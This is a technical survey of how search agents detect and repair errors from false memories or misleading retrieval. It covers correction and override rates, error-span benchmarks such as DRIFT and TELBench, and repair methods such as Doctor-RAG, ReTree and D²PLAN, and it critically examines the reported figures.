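A search agent using DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 37.24% on the same questions, barely more than the closed-book score. The paper does not specify which DeepSeek model gave the closed-book answers. If it was also V4-Flash, the two averages are not enough to tell whether searching changed few answers or corrected many and spoiled about as many others.

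Some successful runs also contain errors that the agent never fixed. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, found at least one harmful error in 36.9% of the runs that ended with a correct answer.

### The rates a correction test needs

Let $W$ be the set of runs in which the model's closed-book answer was wrong and adequate, correct evidence reached its input. Let $R$ be the set in which the closed-book answer was right and the evidence was wrong or irrelevant. If $N_W(x)$ is the number of runs in $W$ that end with outcome $x$, and $N_R(x)$ the number in $R$, then:

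$$\text{correction rate} = \frac{N_W(\text{right answer})}{|W|}, \qquad \text{missed-correction rate} = \frac{N_W(\text{recalled answer})}{|W|}$$

$$\text{mistaken-override rate} = \frac{N_R(\text{retrieved answer})}{|R|}$$

Over all $n$ runs, with $N(x)$ counting every run that ends with outcome $x$:

$$\text{abstention rate} = \frac{N(\text{abstention})}{n}, \qquad \text{no-answer rate} = \frac{N(\text{no usable answer})}{n}$$

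The correction and missed-correction rates need not add up to 100%, because a run in $W$ can also end with a new wrong answer, an abstention or no answer.

The table shows two invented agents, each with 100 runs in $W$ and 100 in $R$.

| Outcome | Agent A, runs in $W$ | Agent A, runs in $R$ | Agent B, runs in $W$ | Agent B, runs in $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 90 | 30 | 30 | 90 |
| Wrong answer from memory | 4 | 0 | 62 | 0 |
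| Wrong answer from the evidence | 0 | 62 | 0 | 4 |
| Abstention | 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| No usable answer | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Both agents answer 120 of 200 questions correctly (60%), with the same abstention rate (5%) and no-answer rate (2%). But Agent A corrects 90% of its wrong memories and abandons 62% of its correct ones, while Agent B corrects 30% and abandons 4%. Agent A should rely less on what it retrieves, and Agent B should rely on it more.

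The mix of questions determines which agent looks better. If 90% of the runs were in $W$, Agent A would score 84% and Agent B 36%. Questions that need no correction hide the difference. If we added 800 questions on which memory and evidence are both right, and both agents answered them all correctly, each agent would score 92% overall. Raising Agent B's correction rate by 10 points would then raise its accuracy by only one point.

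Abstentions need a separate count for each combination of memory and evidence, because abstaining is a failure when good evidence is available and a sensible response when neither source is right. They also affect how often a model appears to repeat its errors. Pagadala and colleagues, who replayed models' own wrong answers, sorted their 26,665 responses as follows:

| Outcome | Responses |
|---|---|
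| Right answer | 7,092 |
| The replayed wrong answer | 9,233 |
| Another wrong answer | 5,292 |
| Abstention | 4,509 |
| No single answer | 256 |
| Technical failure | 283 |

When the passages lacked the answer, Gemma abstained in 57.8% of its responses and Nemotron in 0.6%. Frequent abstentions, like runs that end without an answer, keep the rate of repeated errors among all responses low, even if the model usually repeats its error when it does answer. Counting only definite answers avoids this problem but ignores the errors that abstaining prevented.

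Studies also define abstention differently, so their abstention rates are comparable only if the definitions match. Suppose an agent reports that its sources give two birth years for Loren Bouchard, 1969 and 1970, and doesn't choose between them. *AgentAbstain* (2026) counts a clear report of disagreement as an abstention, and silently picking one source as a failure to abstain. Pagadala and colleagues would probably record "no single answer", because their abstention label requires a statement that the model can't answer. Under Sun and colleagues' Escalate score, an agent that commits to a wrong answer can also get credit if its final message admits the uncertainty.

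Some apparent corrections would have happened without the evidence. If a model recalls Bouchard half the time and Brendon Small the other half, it might answer "Small" closed-book and then "Bouchard" with a passage, whatever the passage contains. A control run with an irrelevant passage estimates how often this happens. If 90% of answers are right with good evidence and 15% with an irrelevant passage, the evidence accounts for a gain of 75 percentage points.

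### Questions about invented people and works

Asking about things that don't exist is one way to keep memory out of a test. *ReSeek* does this with FictionalHot, a set of 5,116 questions based on a sample from six existing benchmarks. GPT-5 replaced the real names with invented ones, such as "Lila Starling" for Taylor Swift, while keeping each question's structure. It also wrote Wikipedia-style articles with new facts, such as a 2007 release date for an album, and the researchers added these articles to a 2018 copy of Wikipedia.

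The table compares FictionalHot with TriviaQA, a set of real trivia questions, for agents and baselines using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Method | TriviaQA | FictionalHot |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 40.8% | 0.1% |
| One retrieval | 58.5% | 1.2% |
| Search-R1 | 61.0% | 3.4% |
| ReSeek | 64.0% | 6.1% |
| ReSeek with live Google search | 69.5% | 0.3% |

The closed-book score of 0.1% shows that the invented names prevented answers from memory, as intended. Google has no pages about the invented entities, and the few right answers in the Google setting came from guesses on yes-or-no questions.

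FictionalHot is less useful for comparing agents, because even the best one failed on about 94% of the questions. *ReSeek* reports that a 3-billion-parameter version of the agent scored 5.9%, and concludes that the test measures reasoning independently of model size. But two scores near zero would look similar even if the larger model reasoned much better. The scores also don't show whether the agents failed to find the new articles or found them and misread them. Giving the agents the right article would distinguish between these failures.

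Invented entities also remove the conflict between memory and retrieved evidence that a correction test needs. A model has no memory of Lila Starling, so it has no false memory to correct and no true one to override by mistake. FictionalHot can measure how well an agent searches and reads, but not the correction or mistaken-override rates defined above.

### Having the facts and using them

Song and colleagues built WebDetective, a benchmark whose questions contain no hints about the route to the answer, to allow for memory instead of excluding it. They started with simple questions whose answers were linked from a Wikipedia page, blocked the direct link, and looked for the shortest other route between the two pages. They kept a route only if Qwen3-235B failed without evidence, succeeded with all of it, and failed whenever they removed any one piece. Two people then reviewed about 450 of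 the surviving questions and accepted 200.

For each link in the chain, $k_i$ is 1 if the agent visited the page that contains the fact, or if the model can supply the fact from memory when asked directly ("Kane Cornes has brother ___"). Otherwise it is 0. An agent has *sufficient knowledge* for a question with $n$ links if:

$$k_1 \times k_2 \times \dots \times k_n = 1$$

If any link is missing, the product is zero. The published version of the benchmark also accepts other routes if a language model can answer the question from the pages the agent visited. An earlier version doesn't describe this rule but reports the same sufficiency scores, so it is unclear how much difference the rule makes.

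Song and colleagues then calculate two F1 scores. Let $S$ be the questions with sufficient knowledge and $I$ the rest, $A$ the questions the agent tried to answer, $A_c$ those it answered correctly, and $N$ those it refused to answer. *Knowledge utilisation* measures how well the agent uses the facts it has, and *good refusal* measures whether it refuses when it lacks them:

$$\text{utilisation} = \frac{2\,|A_c \cap S|}{|S| + |A|}, \qquad \text{good refusal} = \frac{2\,|N \cap I|}{|I| + |N|}$$

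GPT-5, for example, had sufficient knowledge for 158 questions and lacked it for 42. It attempted 197 and refused 3, including 2 of the 42, so its good-refusal score is 4/45, or 8.9%. It answered 88 of the 158 correctly, so its utilisation is 176/355, or 49.6%.

The paper reports percentages, but they determine the underlying counts. The table gives these counts for five of the 25 models tested.

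| Model | Sufficient knowledge | Right with sufficient knowledge | Right without it | Wrong answers | Refusals | Refusals without sufficient knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-Pro | 142 | 83 | 29 | 82 | 6 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 158 | 88 | 13 | 96 | 3 | 2 |
| Grok-4 | 148 | 84 | 17 | 50 | 49 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 148 | 75 | 14 | 72 | 39 | 13 |
| Qwen3-235B | 145 | 41 | 2 | 151 | 6 | 2 |

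GPT-5 and Grok-4 both answered 101 questions correctly, or 50.5%, but GPT-5 gave nearly twice as many wrong answers. Grok-4 refused to answer 49 questions, but it had the facts for 30 of them. Qwen3-235B had sufficient knowledge almost as often as Grok-4 but used it successfully about half as often. These models date from 2025, so the table is better evidence for the method than for how current agents behave.

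The term "sufficient knowledge" overstates what the agent knows. A model may complete "Kane Cornes has brother ___" correctly without realising that the brother is a step towards identifying the father. The direct question supplies the connection that the benchmark was built to hide, so a low utilisation score can mean that the agent never found that connection. The measure also misses some knowledge. GPT-OSS-120B answered 48 questions correctly but had sufficient knowledge, by this definition, for only 32.

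To explain why agents fail when they have the facts, Song and colleagues ask the model again with only the relevant pages it visited. If it still fails, they call the failure *forgetting*, because the model didn't supply the missing links from memory. If it now succeeds, they call the original failure *being led astray* by the rest of the search record. They conclude that forgetting is more common, by 10.35 points on average. By their definitions, every such failure is one type or the other, so the two rates should add up to 100%, but GPT-5's are 17.7% and 32.9%. The published rates therefore don't follow the stated formula, which makes the comparison between the two causes uncertain.

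### Finding the first harmful step

Separate scores for knowledge and its use show what kind of failure occurred, but not where in a run it began. Wang, Feng and colleagues examined whole trajectories, as did Zhan and colleagues, who checked individual claims and actions. Wang, Feng and colleagues gave 465 tasks from GAIA, XBench and BrowseComp to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each in two agent frameworks, which produced 2,790 trajectories. They divided each trajectory into *spans*, stretches of work with a single local goal, such as checking a source or comparing candidates.

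An error span is a part of the agent's run where it introduces, uses or finalises a mistaken or unsupported judgment that affects the path to the answer. A failed search or a tentative guess doesn't count by itself, and neither does a mistake the agent recovers from. Two language models proposed the spans, and human experts accepted, changed or added to them.

In one task, the agent had to find the total points scored in a snooker match identified by the players' breaks, the year the loser turned professional and the referee's career. The agent chose the 2021 UK Championship final before checking these conditions. It later treated the fact that Zhao Xintong turned professional in 2016 as meeting the condition about the loser, although Zhao won the match. Most of the simpler automatic checkers found this contradiction in the seventh span but missed the premature choice in the first.

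At least one error span appeared in 67.7% of trajectories, including 97.3% of those that failed and 36.9% of those that succeeded. The 36.9% mostly reflects correct answers that an agent reached without fixing an unsupported or mistaken judgment. It is not a repair rate, because mistakes the agent recovered from don't count as error spans. Annotators could also see the gold answer, which may have made errors easier to find in failed trajectories.

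A gap in the evidence was the most common fault, but it was not the one most closely associated with failure. Trajectories were more likely to fail if the agent omitted a check, searched among the wrong candidates, stuck to an early candidate or misread a condition. These faults may not cause the failures, since harder questions may produce more of both.

Errors appeared in 2.9% of the spans in which the agent searched, 60.5% of those in which it chose between candidates, and 51.8% of those in which it wrote the final answer. These rates don't show where errors start, because a final answer that relies on an earlier mistake also counts as an error span. In the *Saddle Rash* example, the agent's false belief about the creator would make the final answer an error span too.

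Wang and colleagues also built DRIFT, a system that looks for error spans by following claims through the record:

1. **List the claims.** DRIFT records where each claim first appears, where the agent first relies on it, and which later spans use it.
2. **Check the support.** It labels the evidence for each important claim as direct, weak, missing or conflicting.
3. **Trace the effects.** It marks the spans in which the agent commits to an unsupported or contradicted claim, reuses it or puts it in the answer.

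For *Saddle Rash*, the list would include the claim that Brendon Small created the show. The agent first relies on this claim when it searches for Small's birth date, and no passage supports it.

TELBench, the set used to test DRIFT, contains 1,000 trajectories selected for their clear errors, with an average of about 12 spans each. In the table, F1 measures how well a checker finds all the error spans, and first-error accuracy measures how often the earliest span it marks is the earliest labelled error.

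| Model used as checker | F1, simple prompt | F1, DRIFT | First-error accuracy, simple prompt | First-error accuracy, DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 22.5% | 50.5% | 10.3% | 23.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33.9% | 52.5% | 14.9% | 20.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.9% | 54.9% | 11.3% | 24.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.0% | 48.4% | 15.7% | 19.9% |

DRIFT improved F1 by up to 30 points and first-error accuracy by up to 13.4 points, although the paper's abstract reports gains of up to 30 points in both measures. Picking one span at random from a 12-span trajectory would find the first error about 8% of the time, so the simple prompts did little better than chance. On the 400 hardest trajectories, the best DRIFT result was 12.0%.

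A repair system that returned to the first error DRIFT marked would therefore start in the wrong place about three-quarters of the time. Starting too late would leave the original mistake in the record. Every trajectory in TELBench contains an error, so the test also doesn't show how often DRIFT would mark an error in a trajectory that has none.

### Changing one part and running again

Another way to find the source of an error is to change one part of a run and see whether the outcome changes. Cai and colleagues divided the work between a planner, which writes sub-questions, and a searcher, which answers them. One question was about the paternal grandmother of Hugh Montgomerie, 7th Earl of Eglinton. With Qwen3-1.7B as planner, the system searched for Hugh's mother instead of his father. The searcher correctly returned Anne Livingstone, but the final answer was wrong. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash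 as planner and the same searcher, the system found the father, then the father's mother, and answered correctly, so the error in the first run came from the plan.

Across all questions, replacing the small planner with DeepSeek-V4-Flash raised exact match from 27.86% to 39.18%. Replacing the small searcher as well raised it only to 41.77%. Planning errors therefore seem to lower accuracy more than search errors here, although contamination may explain part of the difference. A planner that has memorized the bridge entity can name it in a sub-question, even though the instructions forbid guesses, and the model that writes the final answer receives those sub-questions.

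Mukhopadhyay and colleagues made a finer change, removing one document that an agent had read and replaying the rest of the run. Their score for a document adds up three effects of removing it: the loss in the answer's F1 ($\Delta_a$), the loss in the quality of the next query's results ($\Delta_q$) and the number of extra turns ($\Delta_t$). They rescale each effect to run from 0 to 1:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\Delta_a + 1}{2} + \frac{\Delta_q + 1}{2} + \frac{\Delta_t + 2}{5}$$

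A document whose removal changes nothing scores 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.4, and a higher score means the document helped. One extra turn adds 0.2 to the score, as much as a 0.4 drop in F1, so a document can count as helpful even if removing it leaves the answer unchanged.

Across 23,322 removals, this score had almost no correlation (−0.026) with how much the document helped a model answer the question directly. The two measures can differ because a document may supply a name to search for but not the answer, as the passage about Linda Lingle did.

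The paper's estimate that 35.7% of documents are *bridge evidence*, useless on their own but helpful to the run, adds little to that result. In the direct test, 3.3% of the documents helped the model answer, and 36.85% scored above 1.4 for helpfulness to the run. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues point out that if the two measures were unrelated, the expected share would be 96.7% × 36.85%, or 35.6%. When they replaced the direct test with search-engine scores, the share was 27.2% and the correlation was still near zero, but this comparison left out 59% of the removals.

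Removing a document usually didn't lower the agent's F1 score. The median change was zero, and the average was a gain of about 2 points. Some documents may have distracted the 7-billion-parameter agent. A replay with nothing removed would show how much of the change is noise.

The same method could test whether evidence caused a correction. If an agent first recalls Small and later answers with Bouchard's birth date, researchers could remove the passage that names Bouchard and replay the run. If the agent returns to Small, the passage probably caused the correction. If it still answers correctly, it may have found the name elsewhere or remembered it.

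### Errors made by model judges

Many of these measurements use language models to grade answers or label steps, and the choice of grader can change which system looks better. When Cai and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter version of Search-R1 as the searcher, exact match was 41.51%, compared with 39.18% for the untrained Qwen3-1.7B. A model judge instead accepted more answers with Qwen (57.38%) than with Search-R1 (54.55%). Exact match rejects correct answers that are worded differently from the reference, and a judge can accept answers that are only nearly right, so a close comparison needs both scores and a human check of the cases where they differ.

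A judge that sees the question may answer it from its own memory instead of comparing the agent's answer with the gold answer. Sun and colleagues therefore hid the question from the judge that graded correctness. Pagadala and colleagues used gpt-oss as their main judge but had a different model grade gpt-oss's own outputs, so that no model was the only judge of its own work.

Model judges can agree and still be wrong. Sun and colleagues measured agreement among GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.2 using AC1, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Agreement was 0.93 to 0.97 on correctness and 0.82 to 0.92 on whether an agent had recognised a problem or admitted uncertainty. Human annotators agreed with each other on only 76.0% of the labels for recognising a problem and 85.3% of those for admitting uncertainty. The human sample was small and AC1 is not directly comparable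 with percentage agreement, but the models may share an interpretation of these labels that people would dispute.

Judging errors matter most when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a model repeats its earlier error in 1% of responses. A judge that catches 95% of these cases, but wrongly flags 2% of the other responses, will report a rate of:

$$0.01 \times 0.95 + 0.99 \times 0.02 = 0.029$$

The reported 2.9% is nearly three times the true rate, and about two-thirds of the flagged responses are false alarms. For a model such as Gemma, whose measured rate with complete evidence was 0.6%, checking every flagged response by hand would take little time and could change the result substantially.

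## Revising the plan and repairing a search while it runs

An agent that plans its searches in advance is less likely to be distracted by a partly relevant page. But if the plan contains a false memory, following it closely misdirects every later search. The agent therefore has to recognise when part of its plan is wrong and reconsider any results that depend on that part.

### Planning before the first search

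Without a plan, an agent bases each query mostly on its latest results, so a partly relevant passage can lead the next query away from the question. In *Plan Before Search*, Qian, Liang and colleagues (2026) train agents to write an ordered list of sub-questions before searching, then work through it. For each sub-question, the agent reasons, searches and summarizes the results in a short note.

They compared these agents with AutoRefine, which condenses its results in the same way but doesn't plan. For all 12 models tested, the planning agents had higher average exact-match scores on multi-hop questions, by a mean of 5.3 points, and did no worse on single-hop questions. The 5.3-point mean is inflated because AutoRefine's training failed on one model. Unlike AutoRefine, the planning agents also trained on example searches beforehand, so planning may not explain the whole gain.

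These agents write one plan and have no step for changing it. Their training can reward them for following the plan even when the plan is wrong, because an agent whose answer shares no words with the gold answer can still earn a partial reward if its reasoning matches the planned sub-questions.

A false memory does less harm if the plan leaves unknown names blank. For the *Saddle Rash* question, an agent could plan to ask "Who created *Saddle Rash*?" and then "When was [the creator] born?", which makes it look up the creator. If it instead plans to ask "When was Brendon Small born?", it skips that search, and following the plan will not add it back.

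### When to rewrite the plan

The clearest reason to rewrite a plan is a passage that refutes one of its assumptions. If the plan assumes that Small created *Saddle Rash* and a passage credits Loren Bouchard, the agent has to replace Small's name and every sub-question that depends on it.

Repeated failure to find support is weaker evidence, but it adds up. Let $A$ be an assumption in the plan, such as "Small created *Saddle Rash*". Suppose a search finds support for $A$ with probability $p$ if it is true and $q$ if it is false. After $k$ failed searches, the odds of $A$ are:

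$$\frac{P(A \mid k \text{ failures})}{P(\text{not } A \mid k \text{ failures})} = \frac{P(A)}{P(\text{not } A)} \times \left(\frac{1-p}{1-q}\right)^k$$

With invented values of $P(A) = 0.7$, $p = 0.6$ and $q = 0.05$, the probability of $A$ falls from 70% to 50% after one failure, 29% after two and 15% after three. This assumes the searches fail independently. If the collection simply lacks the right page, three wordings of the same query will all fail whether or not $A$ is true, and together they are only slightly stronger evidence against $A$ than one failure.

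A rival candidate can also become more likely than the current one before any evidence rules the current one out. In the earlier Bayes' theorem example, a single page put Bouchard ahead of Small, 64% to 28%. The agent should look up Bouchard's birth date next, but it is too early to discard Small.

None of these signs appears in the invented *Saddle Rash* run, where the search for Small's birth date succeeds. The agent could still catch the error by checking where the name in its query came from, since "Brendon Small" appears neither in the question nor in any retrieved passage. *Doctor-RAG* (Jiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses this *entity provenance check* to diagnose searches that have already failed, but an agent could also run it before sending each query. The check would flag correct memories as well as false ones, so the agent should respond to a flag with a quick search before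 considering a new plan.

### Rewriting the plan or editing it in place

Luo, Wu and Feng (2026), in *D²PLAN*, built an agent that changes its plan in response to search results. It consists of two models. The *Reasoner* writes the plan and the queries, and the *Purifier* reads the results, judges whether they help with the current sub-question and passes on the useful parts. The agent works as follows:

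1. The Reasoner writes a list of sub-questions, with placeholders for answers it doesn't have yet.
2. It searches for the answer to the current sub-question. If the results are irrelevant, it rewords the query and tries again, up to a fixed number of times.
3. When it finds an answer, it fills in the placeholder in the next sub-question and makes that sub-question more specific.
4. If every attempt fails, it rewrites the current sub-question and all the remaining ones.

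Luo and colleagues also trained versions of their 3-billion-parameter agent without some of these abilities. The table shows the share of answers that a model judge accepted as correct. FRAMES is a set of realistic questions that draw on several documents.

| Version | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue | FRAMES |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 50.0% | 28.1% | 21.8% |
| Fixed plan | 50.4% | 29.4% | 23.3% |
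| Plan that can change | 52.5% | 33.1% | 26.0% |

A fixed plan added at most 1.5 points, and letting the plan change during the search added another 2.2 to 3.8 points. It is unclear how much of the second gain came from replacing bad sub-questions, because the fixed-plan version also lacked the step that fills in placeholders.

Revising the plan led to more searching. On MuSiQue, after only the first stage of training, the agent averaged 4.45 searches and 1.44 intermediate answers found per question, compared with 2.65 and 1.22 with a fixed plan.

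Many rewritten plans still failed. When the fully trained agent rewrote its plan on MuSiQue, its first new query found an intermediate answer 47% of the time. Only 17.6% of its final answers were correct in these cases, compared with 33.1% across all questions. Questions that lead to a rewrite are probably harder, so these figures don't show that rewriting hurts. Among the errors that remained, a larger share came from runs where the agent recognised that its results were irrelevant and reworded the query several times without success. Sometimes the collection didn't contain the answer.

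The agent can also miss the need for a new plan, because it rewrites the plan only after the Purifier rejects the results. The Purifier would accept Small's biography, since it answers the sub-question "When was Brendon Small born?"

Most agents write a new plan further down the record and keep the old one, so the model can see both. *DIFFUPLAN* (Zhou, Xiong and Tan, 2026) instead edits the plan in place, using a *diffusion language model*, which can blank out part of a text and refill it using the words on both sides. An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so to edit a plan in place, it has to write the new text at the end of the record and have a program copy it into the plan.

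Zhou and colleagues tested both ways of updating a plan on a diffusion model and on the ordinary model it was converted from, using the same training data and search tool. The table gives averages over four multi-hop benchmarks.

| Model | How the plan changes | F1 | Tokens written per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | Edited in place | 50.2 | 338 |
| Diffusion | New version added | 47.8 | 411 |
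| Ordinary | Edited in place | 50.0 | 357 |
| Ordinary | New version added | 49.5 | 425 |

Editing in place cut the text by 16% to 18% for both models. It raised F1 by 2.4 points for the diffusion model and by 0.5 for the ordinary one, a gain small enough to be chance. Old plans in the record therefore seem to do ordinary models little harm.

The diffusion model gained more where the plan needed more revision. Zhou and colleagues grouped the questions by the changes requested by the agent that adds new versions. Editing in place raised F1 by 0.2 points on questions where that agent had requested no changes, and by 7.1 points where it had requested rewrites of upcoming steps.

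Editing the plan doesn't remove the agent's earlier steps from its input. After the agent replaces Small with Bouchard in the plan, its searches for Small, their results and its reasoning about them all remain there.

### Testing a first guess

An agent can use a recalled answer as a hypothesis to test instead of keeping it out of the plan. In *Can Hallucinations Be Useful?*, Sengupta and Wang (2026) have Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answer immediately, without reasoning. The model then lists the facts behind its answer as triples of a subject, a relation and an object, and the system searches for each triple. The model then answers again, given its guess, the triples and the retrieved passages.

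For the *Saddle Rash* question, the model might guess February 15, 1975, and give the triples "*Saddle Rash*, created by, Brendon Small" and "Brendon Small, born on, February 15, 1975". The first triple turns the model's hidden assumption about the creator into a search query, which would probably return the passage naming Bouchard. But the method searches only once, so the model couldn't then look up Bouchard's birth date.

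Sengupta and Wang tested the method on 500 questions from each of three multi-hop benchmarks. The average exact-match score was 14.1% for the guess alone. It rose to 20.2% after retrieval, but only to 14.4% if the model couldn't see its guess and triples when it answered again. The guess apparently helped when the passages were inconclusive.

The second answer corrected 163 of the 1,289 wrong guesses (13%) but replaced 71 of the 211 right ones (34%) with wrong answers. The method still raised accuracy overall because the model rarely guessed correctly. At the same rates, it would lower accuracy for any model whose guesses were right more than about 27% of the time. Sengupta and Wang tried to protect right guesses by skipping the search when the model gave its guess a high enough probability. This avoided the search for about 200 of the 500 questions in each benchmark, but the average score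 fell to 18.6%.

The method also needs a guess that is close to the truth. One question depended on an actor's 1940 film, which the model couldn't recall. It wrote triples with a placeholder for the title, retrieved information about the wrong film and gave a wrong answer.

PruneRAG and RT-RAG instead explore several lines of search and drop the weak ones before committing to an answer. In the same comparison, they scored 12.5% and 10.3%. Both methods require the model to break down questions and judge its own partial answers, which small models do poorly, so the comparison may not hold for larger models. Exploring several lines of search also can't help if the right one isn't among them.

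### Restarting from the first error

Jiao and colleagues developed Doctor-RAG to repair a failed search without starting over. A small trained model reads the whole trajectory, classifies the error and finds where it first appeared. The system keeps the steps before that point and redoes only what the error affected.

The diagnosis model first checks whether the answer is right but worded differently from the gold answer. If it isn't, the model checks whether the retrieved passages contain enough information to answer the question. If they do, the model attributes the failure to the agent's reasoning. If they don't, it checks the agent's queries. A sound query is specific, targets the missing fact and uses only names from the question or earlier passages. If a sound query returned nothing useful, the model attributes the failure to the search engine. Otherwise, it attributes the failure to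 the agent's queries.

The table gives the results for 3,131 failed runs from three agents on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. A larger model, Qwen3.5-Plus, supplied the reference labels for the error types.

| Error | What the system redoes | Share of failed runs | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format: the answer is right but worded differently | The wording of the answer | 12% | 39.5% |
| Reasoning: the agent misused sufficient evidence | The reasoning from the first faulty step | 13% | 24.1% |
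| Retriever: a sound query missed the evidence | The search, with reworded queries and more results | 52% | 17.1% |
| Search: the agent's queries were misdirected or vague | The plan and every search from the first bad query | 22% | 13.1% |

Here is how the method would handle the invented *Saddle Rash* run:

1. **Check the answer.** The agent answered February 15, 1975, and the gold answer is October 10, 1969, so the difference is more than wording.
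2. **Check the evidence.** The only retrieved passage is Small's biography, which can't support the gold answer.
3. **Check the query.** The query was "Brendon Small birth date". Small's name appears in neither the question nor an earlier passage, so this is a search error, and the query is the point of failure.
4. **Repair.** The system removes the query and everything after it. The model then lists the facts it needs, marks each one as supported or missing, and searches for the missing ones.

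The last step can leave the original error in place, because the system cuts the record at the bad query and not at the earlier reasoning where the model named Small as the creator. If the model treats that reasoning as evidence, it will search for Small again. If it instead marks the creator as missing, it will search for the creator, find Bouchard and then look up Bouchard's birth date.

With two 8-billion-parameter models, Doctor-RAG repaired 12.4% to 22.5% of failed runs, depending on the agent and model. Rerunning the whole search repaired 6.9% to 16.6%. Where Jiao and colleagues report times, Doctor-RAG's diagnosis and repair together took 25% to 58% as long as a full rerun.

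A wrong diagnosis seems to lower the repair rate only a little. The diagnosis matched the reference label in 81.3% of runs overall, but in only 62.0% of those with search errors. The repair rate was 22.1% when the labels matched and 10.5% when they didn't, but runs that are hard to diagnose may also be hard to repair. In a separate test, Jiao and colleagues retried the repairs on the 587 misdiagnosed runs using the reference labels, and the repair rate rose only from 17.2% to 19.8%. (It is unclear why the 17.2% differs from the earlier 10.5%, since both describe misdiagnosed runs.) Many of the misdiagnoses confused retriever errors with search errors, which have similar repairs.

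These results overstate what the method could do during a live search. Jiao and colleagues repaired only runs they already knew were wrong, and they gave the diagnosis model the gold answer. A live agent would have to decide which answers to repair and would sometimes make a correct answer wrong, which this test could not measure. The repair for format errors also produces at least ten versions of the answer and counts as a success if any of them matches the gold answer. These repairs make up about a quarter of all successful repairs.

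### Replacing a claim and what followed from it

*Self-Correcting Long-Horizon Search Agents via Tree-Structured Memory* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents ReTree, which repairs a search while it runs and doesn't need the gold answer. ReTree stores the search as a tree, and each query normally adds a node with a short summary and up to six facts from the retrieved passages, each linked to its source. To choose its next query, the model is given only the latest summary and the five most relevant facts from the path leading to it.

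The paper illustrates a repair with a company's chief executive. The first node gives the chief executive as Alice, the second gives Alice's birthplace as Country X, and the third gives the capital of Country X. A new page then names Bob as the chief executive. The repair has four steps:

1. **Detect the conflict.** The model checks whether the new fact and the old one give incompatible values for the same attribute of the same thing at the same time. If Alice had held the job ten years earlier, there would be no conflict.
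2. **Confirm it.** A second check considers which claim has better support and how the fact has changed before, so that the system doesn't keep switching between two answers.
3. **Correct the source of the error.** The system finds the node where "Alice" first appeared, replaces the fact and its source, and has the model rewrite the summary.
4. **Remove what followed.** The system deletes the nodes about Country X and resumes the search with Bob.

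Yang and colleagues tested the last two steps by comparing ReTree with a system that replaces the false fact but keeps everything that followed from it. Both systems used Qwen3-8B and the same method for detecting conflicts. On 2,149 questions from four benchmarks, a model judge accepted 44.0% of ReTree's answers and 40.4% of the simpler system's. An agent with the full record in its input scored 30.1%. ReTree used 7% to 11% more model calls and 10% to 13% more tokens than the simpler system.

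It is less certain that the repairs caused the gain. ReTree returned to an earlier node in only 9.6% to 17.5% of runs, depending on the benchmark. If those runs produced the whole 3.6-point gain, their accuracy must have risen by at least 21 points. That is possible, but each system was run with only one random seed, and ReTree's exact-match score was slightly lower than the simpler system's on two of the four benchmarks.

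ReTree depends heavily on its conflict checks, because a missed conflict leaves the error in place and a false alarm can delete useful work. Even a correct repair removes every later node, including any that didn't depend on the false claim, so the agent may have to find some facts again. The source links can also be unreliable. On 600 questions from FRAMES, only 44.5% of the passages cited in ReTree's answers supported the claims attached to them.

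ReTree would probably not repair the *Saddle Rash* run, because its tree stores only facts from retrieved passages. The false claim that Small created the show came from the model's memory, so the tree would contain Small's correct birth date but not the claim that made it seem relevant. If a later page credited Bouchard with creating the show, ReTree would find no contradiction in the tree and would add the credit as another node.

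### Answering afresh from the sources

In *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction*, Diehl and Lim (2026) keep the agent's reasoning out of the final answer instead of trying to repair it. During the search, the agent lists what it still needs to know and what it has concluded, and uses both lists to choose what to read next. A program separately stores an exact copy of every sentence the agent reads. When the search ends, the same model receives only the question and the stored sentences, and answers from those.

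One example question asks for the aunt of Humphrey, 2nd Earl of Buckingham. The passages identify Eleanor de Bohun as his mother and Mary de Bohun as Eleanor's sister. An agent using Reflexion, which retries after writing feedback on its failures, read these facts in all five attempts but answered "Eleanor de Bohun" each time. In a separate demonstration run of Diehl and Lim's method, the agent also reached a wrong answer during the search, but the final call correctly answered "Mary de Bohun".

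The table gives averages for GPT-4.1 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. For each question, the agents chose what to read from 10 or 20 paragraphs.

| Method | F1 | Model calls per question | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 47.9 | 3.2 | $0.003 |
| Fresh final answer | 66.9 | 4.9 | $0.007 |
| Checking each action before taking it | 47.5 | 35.3 | $0.027 |
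| Reflexion, up to five attempts | 58.6 | 12.4 | $0.011–0.013 |

The experiment stopped Reflexion as soon as an answer matched the gold answer, an advantage no live agent would have. The ordinary agent was at a disadvantage because it more often gave answers in a format the scoring program couldn't read. The new method still scored higher than the ordinary agent when Diehl and Lim counted only questions on which both gave readable answers.

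With so few paragraphs, the model can also read them all and answer in a single call, which cost less than a quarter as much as the new method. The new method beat the single call by about 6 points with each model on 2WikiMultiHopQA, but did not beat it on the other two benchmarks. A single call isn't practical for a large collection, so Diehl and Lim also tested search over 5.23 million Wikipedia paragraphs. With GPT-4.1 Mini, the new method's F1 was 61.7, compared with 48.3 for the ordinary agent and 57.0 for Reflexion. With Haiku, it was 61.4, above the ordinary agent's 57.1 but below Reflexion's 62.2.

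The effect of the final call is clearest in runs where the agent had already submitted an answer during the search. In 909 such runs with GPT-4.1 Mini, the final call added 254 exact matches and lost 33 existing ones. In 409 runs with Haiku, it added 55 and lost 20. Some of these changes affected only the wording.

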